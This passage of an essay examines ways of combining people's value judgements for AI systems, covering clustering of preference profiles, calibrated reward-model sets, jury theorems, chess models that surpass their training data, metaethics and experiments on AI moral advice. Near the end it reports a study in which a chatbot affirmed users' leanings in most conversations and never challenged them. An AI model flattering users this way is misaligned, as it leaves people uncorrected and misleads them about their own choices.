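If the sources fail the test, the simplest alternative to a single profile is to report the distribution of ratings for each value, such as the share of sources that gave each rating. This preserves the disagreement about each value, but doesn't show which ratings came from the same source. In the first section's table, each value has one rating of 8, one of 5 and one of 2. The distributions would be the same if one source had rated every value 8, another had rated every value 5 and the third had rated every value 2, even though none of these sources would have prioritised any value over another. Publishing some complete profiles alongside the distributions solves this problem.

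Another option is to keep one profile and mark the disputed values. If a hospital's staff agree on the importance of honesty and privacy but are divided over loyalty to colleagues, the hospital might report a single rating for each of the first two and the full distribution of ratings for the third. This works well when people disagree about only a few values. If they disagree about most of them, few values will have a single rating, and it makes more sense to look for groups whose members share a profile.

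### Learning several profiles from choices

In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) looked for such groups in people's choices. They used a Swiss survey in which 388 train travellers each made nine choices between two routes, and assumed that three values guided these choices: saving time, saving money and comfort. The method starts with provisional profiles. It assigns each traveller to the profile that best predicts their choices, refits every profile to its members, and repeats these two steps. Occasional random changes help it escape poor solutions.

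*Representativeness* is the average share of a traveller's choices that their assigned profile predicts. *Conciseness* is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar profiles disagree, so near-duplicate profiles lower it. Adding profiles generally raises representativeness and lowers conciseness.

A single profile represented 80.7 per cent of choices and gave nearly all its weight to comfort. Two profiles represented 81.5 per cent and three 84.5 per cent. With three, the average results over ten runs were:

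| Main value | Weight of that value | Travellers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comfort | 0.92 | 262 |
| Time | 0.70 | 88 |
| Cost | 0.89 | 38 |

Three profiles match only about a third of a choice more per traveller than one profile does, and some of that gain may be due to chance. Suppose two profiles disagree on three of a traveller's nine choices, and the traveller makes those three at random. On average, each profile will match 1.5 of the three, but the better-fitting one will match 2.25. Picking the better fit therefore raises the share of choices matched by about 8 percentage points, even though the traveller belongs to neither group. Testing on choices not used in the fitting would be fairer.

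People's reasons for travelling, which the method did not use, are better evidence that the groups are real. In the time group, 23 per cent were on business, compared with 9 per cent of all travellers, and in the cost group, 16 per cent were going shopping, compared with 8 per cent of all travellers. These differences also suggest that the groups partly reflect circumstances, since the same person might care about time on a business trip and about cost on a shopping trip.

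It is less clear that one profile failed because people differ. When Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues fitted a more flexible formula that ignored the meanings of the three values, a single version for everybody matched about 96 per cent of the choices, though some of that match may be due to overfitting. But a weighted sum of three values may also be too simple to describe how people choose a train, in which case adding profiles partly makes up for a poor formula.

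A 2026 sequel, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, did hold back data, and tested a new version of the method on simulated agents whose value systems were known. For 15 firefighters with five different value systems, the method found four or five groups and matched 97 per cent of the held-back preferences. For 28 car drivers with 14 value systems, it found four to six groups and matched 91 per cent. So a few profiles can predict most preferences in a varied population, but the number of profiles doesn't show how many value systems the population has.

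### Agreements within limits

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues let the groups form through negotiation between software agents, one for each source. An agent connects to others whose profiles lie within its limit, then repeatedly moves towards its neighbours while its own preferences pull it back. Connections form and break as the profiles shift, and the agents that remain connected end up sharing a profile. No central computer has to collect everyone's values, which may matter when the data are sensitive.

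They applied this to 876 participants in the Dutch consultation on energy policy and to 36 countries in the European Values Study, using several limits based on the distances between profiles:

| Limit | Groups of Dutch participants | Groups of countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower quartile of distances | 45 | 11 |
| Median distance | 8 | 2 |
| Upper quartile | 3 | 1 |
| Largest distance | 1 | Not tested |

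Many of the 45 groups contained only one person. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues prefer the division into eight groups, which kept most of the gain in closeness to people's own profiles. It also revealed a conflict that a single profile would hide. Becoming a sustainable energy provider for the whole of the Netherlands ranked first of six policies under one group's profile and last under another's.

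One of the two groups of countries was mainly Eastern European but also included Italy and Portugal, and it leaned towards religiosity. The other was mainly Western European and leaned towards permissiveness.

The groups were closer to their members' values than the single composites of Lera-Leri and colleagues, but this is almost guaranteed when each group can have its own profile. A more serious problem is that the limits don't fully protect the sources, because the method compares each agent's current position with its neighbours' current positions, not with its own starting position. Suppose four equally weighted sources rate a policy 0, 3, 6 and 9, and none accepts a gap of more than 4. Each is close enough to the next to connect, and all four settle on 4.5, which is too far from the original ratings of the first and last sources. A final check against the original profiles would catch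 this.

### Matching the share of people who disagree

Developers who train language models often don't know which judgements came from the same person, so they can't sort people into groups. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a small set of reward models whose disagreements match those of the annotators. A set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for any two answers, the weighted share of reward models that score one higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. If 70 per cent of annotators prefer the first answer, the reward models that score it higher should have 70 per cent of the total weight.

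The error is the average squared difference between the two shares. In this example, a single reward model that always scores the first answer higher has an error of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. Three equally weighted models, two of which score it higher, have an error of about 0.001.

A small set of reward models can be fairly accurate on every pair at once. One way to build such a set is to draw *k* people at random and give each a reward model that reproduces their preferences. If a share *p* of the population prefers an answer, the expected squared error is *p*(1 − *p*)/*k*, which is never more than 1/(4*k*). Five models therefore keep the expected squared error at or below 0.05, and 25 keep it at or below 0.01, however large the population is. This proves that good small sets exist, but finding a perfect one is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt.

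Halpern and colleagues therefore build the set one model at a time, training each on the disagreement that the earlier ones fail to explain. They tested this on four datasets, three with human annotators and one with simulated preferences. On prompts held back from training, two to four models had a lower error than any single fixed ranking could achieve, and the gains levelled off at around six models. One model that predicts percentages might match the annotators just as well, but it would give a developer only one set of scores to train on, whereas a developer can use each model in a set to train a different version of the chatbot.

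A calibrated set could include a model that almost everyone disagrees with. Halpern and colleagues prove that removing such outliers reduces accuracy only slightly, but the guarantee is useful only when the error is tiny. If the error is 0.01 and the best single model contradicts a quarter of people's judgements, a model counts as an outlier under the theorem only if it contradicts more than 80 per cent of them.

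The models also don't correspond to real groups of people. Suppose half a population ranks three answers *x*, *y*, *z* and the other half ranks them *z*, *y*, *x*. Every pair splits 50 to 50. Every pair would also split 50 to 50 if half ranked them *y*, *x*, *z* and half *z*, *x*, *y*, but then *y* would be the favourite of half the people instead of nobody. Comparisons that don't record who made them can't distinguish these two populations, so it would be a mistake to label one of the models "the conservative view".

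A chatbot using such a set could present the range of answers, merge them, let users choose the version that suits them, or pick a version with probability proportional to its weight. Halpern and colleagues accept that on highly contested issues a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

### How many profiles, and who chooses between them

None of these methods determines how many profiles to keep. The method for train travellers always used as many as the researchers allowed, up to 12. Its combined score for representativeness and conciseness was best with two profiles, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues chose three because two profiles were hardly better than one. In the Dutch case, the number depends on the limits the researchers set.

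It is reasonable to add a profile only if it improves predictions of judgements not used in the fitting and would change decisions often enough to matter. The groups should also reappear when someone repeats the analysis with a different sample. There may also be moral reasons to stop adding profiles early. Halpern and colleagues prefer small sets partly because a separate model for every user could reinforce people's biases and create echo chambers.

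Keeping several profiles is most useful when different people can have different outcomes. A railway's app can recommend the fastest route to one traveller and the cheapest to another. But if the railway has to choose one timetable, it must combine the profiles. Giving each of the three profiles one vote would let the time and cost groups outvote the comfort group, although together they contain only 126 of the 388 travellers. Weighting the votes by group size would let the comfort group win every time.

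In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) makes this step explicit. Her system keeps a personal reward model for each annotator and selects some annotators as a jury. When the AI system has to give one answer, it generates several candidates, the jury's models rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner. To represent changing values, developers can add jurors without retraining the whole system. Freedman tested this with simulated annotators from three centuries. Three-quarters of those from the sixteenth century gave equality a strongly negative weight, while 70 per cent of those from the twenty-first gave it a strongly positive one. Both the make-up of the jury and the voting rule could change the outcome substantially.

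So the objection that someone must still choose is correct. But a jury like Freedman's makes the choice easier to inspect than a single reward model does, because anyone with access to the rankings can rerun the vote with different jurors or another rule. The choice also sometimes has no effect on the decision. For example, both groups of European countries judged divorce more favourably than adoption by homosexual couples, so a decision that depended only on that order would be the same under either profile.

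## Whether a composite can be better than all its sources

### What averaging corrects

On any single value, the mean always lies between the sources' lowest and highest ratings. If every source rates animal welfare between 0 and 3 and the right rating is 8, no weighting will bring the composite above 3. But a profile covers several values, and the composite as a whole can be closer to the right profile than any source's is.

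Suppose there is a right profile for honesty, loyalty and fairness, and that it is (5, 5, 5). We can measure a source's error by squaring its distance from the right rating on each value and adding up the squares. In the first section's table, Source A rates the values 8, 5 and 2, so its error is 9 + 0 + 9 = 18. Sources B and C also have errors of 18. The mean profile, (5, 5, 5), has an error of 0, because each source overrates one value and underrates another, and these mistakes cancel when the ratings are averaged.

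If every rating is 2 higher, source A's ratings become 10, 7 and 4, with an error of 25 + 4 + 1 = 30, and the other two sources also have errors of 30. The mean profile is (7, 7, 7), with an error of 12. This is still better than every source, but averaging has not removed any of their *shared bias*, an error in the same direction in most sources.

In both cases the mean's error is 18 less than the sources' errors, and this is no coincidence. Let *t* be the right rating of a value, *rᵢ* the rating from source *i*, and *m* the mean rating. Each source's error has two parts:

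*rᵢ* − *t* = (*rᵢ* − *m*) + (*m* − *t*)

Squaring both sides and averaging over the sources gives

average of (*rᵢ* − *t*)² = average of (*rᵢ* − *m*)² + (*m* − *t*)² + 2(*m* − *t*) × average of (*rᵢ* − *m*)

The last term is zero because deviations from a mean cancel out. Rearranging what remains gives

(*m* − *t*)² = average of (*rᵢ* − *t*)² − average of (*rᵢ* − *m*)²

The error of the mean equals the average error of the sources minus their spread. *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) credits this identity to a 1995 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby and uses it to explain why averaging several prediction models tends to work better than using one. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves it for unequal weights as well.

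The spread doesn't depend on *t*, so we can calculate how much better the mean is than the average source without knowing the right answer, but not how much error the mean still has. If the right profile were (1, 1, 1), below every rating in the original table, each source would have an error of 66 and the mean an error of 48. For each value, one source's rating of 2 is closer to 1 than the mean's 5, but it is a different source each time, so the mean still has a smaller total error than any source.

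Averaging more sources reduces the errors that differ between them but not the bias they share. Suppose each source rates a value 2 points too high on average, and the sources vary independently around that average with a standard deviation of 3. The expected squared error is 4 + 9 = 13 for one source, 4 + 1 = 5 for the mean of nine, and just over 4 for the mean of a thousand.

The mean always does at least as well as the average source, but it can do worse than the best one. If three sources rate privacy 8, 4 and 3 and the right rating is 8, the mean is 5. Its squared error is 9, compared with an average of about 13.7 for the sources and 0 for the first source. It would be better to use the first source alone if we knew it was right, but we can rarely know this about values.

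Todorov, Müller and colleagues found a similar result in *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, where they had five language models vote on 1,000 dilemmas like those in the Moral Machine. They compared the models' preferences on nine attributes, such as age and species, with those of the human players. The average gap was 0.209 for the pooled votes, compared with an average of 0.277 across the five individual models. The pool was closer to the human players than four of the models were, but the fifth, Qwen, was closer than the pool, with a gap of 0.111.

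Two attributes account for Qwen's lead. The human players favoured people who were obeying the law and, slightly, pedestrians over passengers. All five models fell below the human figures on both attributes, and four leaned the opposite way. The models' errors varied more on the other seven attributes, where the published figures imply that the pool was closer to human preferences than any single model, with a gap of about 0.09 compared with 0.12 for Qwen.

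The shared error may not be real, however. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* found that most GPT-4o models favoured pedestrians and law-abiding people more strongly than humans do. The two studies may conflict because they tested different models or because one of the analyses reversed a sign.

Taking the best rating of each value, instead of averaging, requires knowing which source is right about that value. In the original table, the highest ratings give the profile (8, 8, 8). This adds up to 24, so it is impossible if the weights must add up to 15, as each source's do. Scaling it down to 15 gives (5, 5, 5), which is the mean again. Even without a fixed total, the highest rating need not be the best, since a source can rate loyalty too highly.

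### Jury theorems

With squared errors, a larger group is at least as accurate on average as a smaller one of the same kind. *Are Ensembles Getting Better all the Time?* (2023) shows that this holds for any *convex* measure of error, one on which the error of an average never exceeds the average error. Scoring answers only as right or wrong is not convex. Under that scoring, a growing group's verdict eventually becomes more reliable if it is converging on the right answer and less reliable if it is converging on the wrong one.

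*Condorcet's jury theorem*, from the eighteenth century, gives conditions for the good outcome. A group votes on a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer. If each member is right with the same probability, above one half, and their votes are independent, a majority is more likely to be right the larger the group is, and the probability approaches 1. If each member's probability is below one half, the opposite happens:

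| Each member is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% of the time | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 40% of the time | 35% | 25% | 2% |

Dietrich and List prove a version for the median. Each source must rate a value too high less than half the time, and too low less than half the time. If the sources are independent and equally reliable, a larger group's median is at least as likely to be exactly right, and this probability also approaches 1 as the group grows. A source can meet the condition without being right very often. It might rate a value too low 45 per cent of the time, too high 45 per cent and correctly only 10 per cent.

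A small bias in one direction is enough to break the condition. If each source has a 55 per cent chance of rating a value too high, the median of a large group will almost certainly be too high. Galton's crowd may well have had such a bias, since more than half of the guesses were too high.

The theorem also applies to several connected issues. If the sources are competent on all of them, the medians become less likely to contradict one another as the group grows, because each median approaches the true answer on its issue and the true answers are consistent.

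Dietrich and List call their own assumptions "very unrealistic". Differences in reliability are the lesser problem, because the median still becomes almost certain to be correct as sources are added, provided they are competent on average. Independence is harder to defend, since people talk to one another, read the same things and grow up in the same culture. Defining the situation to include every influence the sources share makes their remaining errors independent. But it is then no longer plausible that the sources are competent in every situation, because some shared influences are misleading.

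Dietrich and List therefore also prove a weaker theorem, in which sources only *tend* to be competent, meaning that situations in which they are reliable to a given degree are at least as probable as situations in which they are unreliable to the same degree. Larger groups are still more accurate, but if some situations are misleading, their accuracy levels off below 100 per cent.

Suppose, for example, that a common upbringing misleads people on 20 per cent of moral questions. Each person is right 30 per cent of the time on those questions and 70 per cent of the time on the rest. One person is then right 62 per cent of the time overall, and a majority vote of 11 people is right about 75 per cent of the time. Because larger groups are more likely to get the misleading questions wrong, no group, however large, can do better than 80 per cent.

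For centuries most people in many societies accepted slavery, and surveying a million of them would have been no better than surveying a thousand. Someone who cites a jury theorem to support a composite needs a reason other than agreement to think people are more often right than wrong about the question.

### Chess models that beat their sources

Chess makes it easier to test whether a composite has surpassed its sources, because games have winners. For *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained neural networks on records of games from Lichess, a free chess site, keeping only games between players rated below a certain level. The networks learned to predict the next character of a game's written record, without being given the board, the players' ratings or the rules. Each network then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three levels, and lost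 a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them.

The successful networks beat their sources only at a low *temperature*, a setting that makes a network nearly always play the move to which it gives the highest probability. This is in effect a majority vote among the sources. Zhang and colleagues prove that a network that instead imitates its sources perfectly, making each move exactly as often as they do, cannot beat the best of them, because its expected result is the average of theirs.

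Zhang and Malach (2024), in a blog post also called *Transcendence*, illustrate this with two players facing the same position. To add numbers, suppose each player makes the best move 40 per cent of the time and a particular blunder 60 per cent of the time, and the two players' blunders are different. A perfect imitation of the pair would play the best move 40 per cent of the time and each blunder 30 per cent of the time. A network that always picks the most common move would play the best move every time, although each player usually blunders.

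In the experiment, the gain was concentrated in a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000 network's probability of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 in some positions.

Zhang and colleagues explain the third network's failure by saying that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes scattered mistakes, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes scattered mistakes. They found that stronger players' moves varied less, at least in positions common enough to measure. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because stronger players might simply agree more on good moves. A more direct test would check whether the mistakes of 1500-rated players are more alike than those of weaker players.

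*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can surpass its sources. In *skill denoising*, it removes their scattered mistakes. In *skill selection*, it relies on different sources for different questions. In *skill generalization*, it combines what the sources know to answer questions that none of them could. Zhang and colleagues say that their chess results are evidence only of denoising, not of new ideas.

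The method works for values only if unusual judgements are mistakes. An unusual chess move is often a blunder, and the result of the game helps to show it, but an unusual moral judgement might come either from carelessness or from the one person who has noticed something important. Picking the most common answer discards both. It also hides how divided people are, as the majority labels for hate speech do, and it can turn moderate preferences into extreme ones.

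Language models show signs of this. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* reports that the preference for sparing humans over pets was about 0.9 in most GPT-4o models and 0.6 among people. But the same models favored the young less strongly than people did, at about 0.2 compared with 0.5, so majority voting can't be the whole explanation.

### What "better" means for values

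When Todorov and colleagues let their five models debate each dilemma before deciding, the gap between the models' decisions and human preferences grew from 0.209 to 0.315. The models converged on simple rules, such as always saving humans. Todorov and colleagues don't call the new decisions morally worse, because they had only human preferences to compare them with. A composite of values could be better than its sources by being truer, more coherent, more impartial or better informed. The last three are easier to check than the first.

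A composite can be more coherent than any of its sources if they contradict themselves in different places. Suppose nine people apply the same principle to ten cases, and each makes a mistake on a different case. The majority then applies the principle correctly in all ten, though none of the nine did. The contradiction about placebos shows that combining judgements can also make a composite less coherent than its sources. Even a perfectly coherent composite can be deeply prejudiced.

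A composite can be more *impartial* than any of its sources. Suppose three sisters must divide an inheritance, and each proposes half for herself and a quarter for each of the others. The mean gives each of them a third, which is fairer than any of the proposals. But if all three leave out a brother, the mean leaves him out too. Averaging removes the sources' favouritism towards themselves but not their shared favouritism towards the group they belong to. Nearly every composite leaves out future generations and animals in the same way.

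Making a composite *better informed* than its sources usually takes more than averaging. Suppose three councillors are assessing a new road. All three know about the same benefits, which they score at +2, and each has discovered a different drawback, which she scores at −1. So each scores the road at +1, and the mean is also +1. If they shared what they knew, the score would be 2 − 3 = −1, and they would reject the road. Averaging can't produce this result, because an average always lies within the range of the scores. Reaching it requires the councillors' reasons as well as their ratings.

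### Whether there is a right answer

Calling a composite *truer* than its sources assumes there is something for them to be right or wrong about. *Moral realists* think there is, and that it doesn't depend on what anyone believes. They can point out that hardly anyone who condemns slavery thinks it was acceptable while most people accepted it. Moral disagreement doesn't refute realism, since people also disagree about history and physics. The lack of an instrument that detects moral facts doesn't refute it either. No instrument detects that people ought to believe what the evidence supports, yet critics of realism rely on this norm whenever they argue.

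For a moral realist, each source is evidence about what is morally true, so combining sources makes sense for the same reason as combining estimates of an ox's weight. The main difficulty is shared bias. In 2006 the philosopher Sharon Street argued that natural selection strongly influenced what people value, for instance by making them care more about their own children than about strangers. If moral truths are independent of us, she argued, it would be a remarkable coincidence if selection had led us to them. Realists reply that selection also gave people the ability to reason, and that by reasoning they have discovered far more in mathematics, and perhaps in ethics, than their ancestors needed to survive.

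*Constructivists* think that the right values are those that a suitable procedure would produce. For Rawls, principles of justice are those that people would choose without knowing what position they would have in society. For the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. On these views, a whole society can be mistaken because its members haven't followed the procedure properly, even if no moral facts exist independently of anyone's reasoning. A composite can also be better than its sources by being closer to what the procedure would produce. For example, the sisters' equal shares are closer than any sister's own proposal to what they would agree on if none knew which sister she was.

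However, someone has to choose the procedure, and small differences in it can change the result. Like Rawls, Harsanyi asked what people would choose without knowing their position in society, but he assumed that they would have an equal chance of being anyone and would maximise expected utility. He concluded that they would choose the society with the highest average utility, whereas Rawls thought they would protect the worst-off. Constructivists can answer that some procedures express commitments that anyone who reasons with others already has, but they disagree about which commitments those are.

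*Moral sceptics* deny that there is anything to get right. In 1977 the philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that moral disagreement mostly reflects different ways of life. He suggested that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. On this view, the *t* in the error formula stands for nothing when the sources are rating values, and the jury theorems don't apply. Sceptics can also explain why history looks like moral progress. We judge the past by present standards, so the standards closest to ours will always seem the best.

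Sceptics can still think that some composites are better than others. Most people want their values to be consistent and not to rest on false beliefs, so a composite can improve on its sources by the sources' own standards. But a sceptic has to accept that if slaveholders were consistent and well informed, their values would contain no mistake. Many people can't believe this. Sceptics reply that their disbelief isn't evidence against it.

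Someone building a composite can correct factual errors and contradictions without settling this dispute, because all three views count these corrections as improvements. The views disagree when the sources are informed and consistent but still give animals no weight. A realist can say that all the sources are wrong, a constructivist's answer depends on whether the procedure takes account of animals, and a sceptic will see no error to correct. Anyone who raises the weight of animal welfare in that case should present the change as their own moral judgement, not as a result of combining the sources.

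### Ideal observers and extrapolated volition

Some philosophers have proposed asking what people would value under better conditions, not just what they value now. In 1952 Roderick Firth suggested that an act is right if an *ideal observer* would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine everyone's experiences, has no personal interest or passion in the matter, and is consistent, but is otherwise a normal person.

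Peter Railton later used a related idea to define what is good for a particular person. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and longs for a glass of milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. If a whole group of travellers made the same mistake, any average of their preferences would favour milk, but Railton's method would favour clear fluids for all of them.

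It is less clear that fully informed people would agree about morality. The philosopher Richard Brandt objected to Firth that two ideal observers could know all the facts and still react differently because they started with different attitudes. Others, including David Sobel and Connie Rosati, doubt that anyone could know what every kind of life is like, since the experiences that teach someone to appreciate one life may make them unable to appreciate another. Choosing the ideal conditions also involves moral judgements. Firth's observer is dispassionate, but someone who thinks compassion reveals what matters would want a different observer.

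In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this kind of idea to all of humanity. He proposed guiding a very powerful AI by our *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, were more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. The AI would act on those wishes only where they agree.

Yudkowsky gives the case of a man who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. The man's decision is to take box A, but his volition is to get the diamond, so someone helping him should hand him box B. Yudkowsky then distinguishes several things that make extrapolation harder. *Spread* is uncertainty about what a person would want, *muddle* is conflict within the person's own wishes, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The man with the boxes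 would understand at once, but a wish he would form only after centuries of reflection might seem alien to him.

This proposal addresses the main weakness of averaging. If everyone underweights a value because of the same false belief, extrapolation can correct all their ratings, and the result may lie outside the range of those ratings. It also avoids permanently fixing the values of one period, which is a strong reason to prefer it to a composite of today's opinions if the result will have lasting power.

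But the AI's designers would have to decide whose wishes to extrapolate and what counts as knowing more or growing up further together. The order in which people meet new arguments could change what they conclude. The extrapolated wishes might also overlap very little, and the proposal would then give hardly any guidance on the questions that divide people most.

An extrapolated profile is also hard to check. We can compare a mean with the ratings it came from, but an extrapolated profile is supposed to differ from what people currently say, so an error can look just like moral progress. Small steps are easier to test. A developer could predict how people's judgements would change if they learned one fact, then tell them the fact and see whether the prediction was right. Discussion experiments show that people change their judgements, though sometimes because of social pressure instead of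 better reasons. If a method fails to predict small changes, we shouldn't trust it to predict large ones, but success with small changes would be only weak evidence that it can predict the results of centuries of reflection.

### People who prefer AI moral advice

Language models learn from the writing of a great many people, so one might hope that their moral advice is already better than any single adviser's. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes the hope that AI advisers will be more consistent, impartial and rational than humans because they are free of personal prejudice and emotional attachment. It also reports the criticism that this hope assumes stable, universal moral principles, and the suggestion that AI advisers should help people reflect instead of giving verdicts.

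Several experiments have found that people rate AI moral reasoning highly. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 299 American adults moral evaluations written by people or by GPT-4, without saying which were which. According to the British Psychological Society, participants tended to rate the AI's evaluations as more virtuous, intelligent, trustworthy and rational. But the human writers were undergraduates, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 could match an expert. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply to the study, attributes the higher ratings to the AI's writing style.

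Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, set a harder test by comparing GPT-4's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, his New York Times column. They gave GPT-4 an example of Appiah's writing to make the styles similar. In a pilot study, people who didn't know the source found the AI's advice more useful in 57 per cent of choices. Among academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, the figure was 55.5 per cent, but the group was too small to rule out chance. When people rated pieces of advice separately, the ratings did not differ significantly.

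The main study, with 642 people, had three conditions:

| What people knew | Share of choices favouring AI |
| --- | --- |
| The dilemma only | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice and who wrote them | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice but not who wrote them | 53.7% |

The results are good evidence that people found GPT-4's advice about as useful as a distinguished philosopher's, but much weaker evidence that it was morally as good. Naming the writers lowered the AI's share by seven percentage points between the last two conditions, even though the advice was identical, so people's choices don't depend only on its content. *A moral Turing test* likewise found that people agreed more with moral justifications they believed came from humans, whatever the real source. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that their participants judged the substance of the advice and its delivery together.

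People may also approve of advice because it agrees with them. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants how they would divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. People rated the AI as considerably more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers. But in 87 per cent of conversations the AI affirmed what the person was inclined to do, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers, and it never openly challenged anyone. With both kinds of adviser, the more closely people thought the advice matched their own opinion, the less manipulative they tended to find the adviser.

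When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how it would divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Its advice showed little of the generosity of its own answers. An adviser that adapts this much to each person can't correct that person's values much. The advice also had no clear effect on behaviour. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences were not statistically significant.

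Approval is least informative when the adviser and the raters share a bias. People often judge harm caused by doing nothing more leniently than harm caused by acting. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports a study in which language models showed this bias more strongly than people did. Raters who also favour inaction could easily mistake such advice for wisdom. They might also mark down an adviser whose judgement was better than theirs. The moral graph is open to the same objection, since it relies on participants to recognise which values are wiser than their own.

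Some errors in moral advice can be detected without relying on people's approval. The models that PsyPost describes also had a bias between answering "yes" and "no" that people didn't share. Such a bias can lead a model to recommend one action when asked whether to report a colleague and a different one when asked whether to stay silent. At least one of those recommendations must be mistaken, even if people rate both highly.
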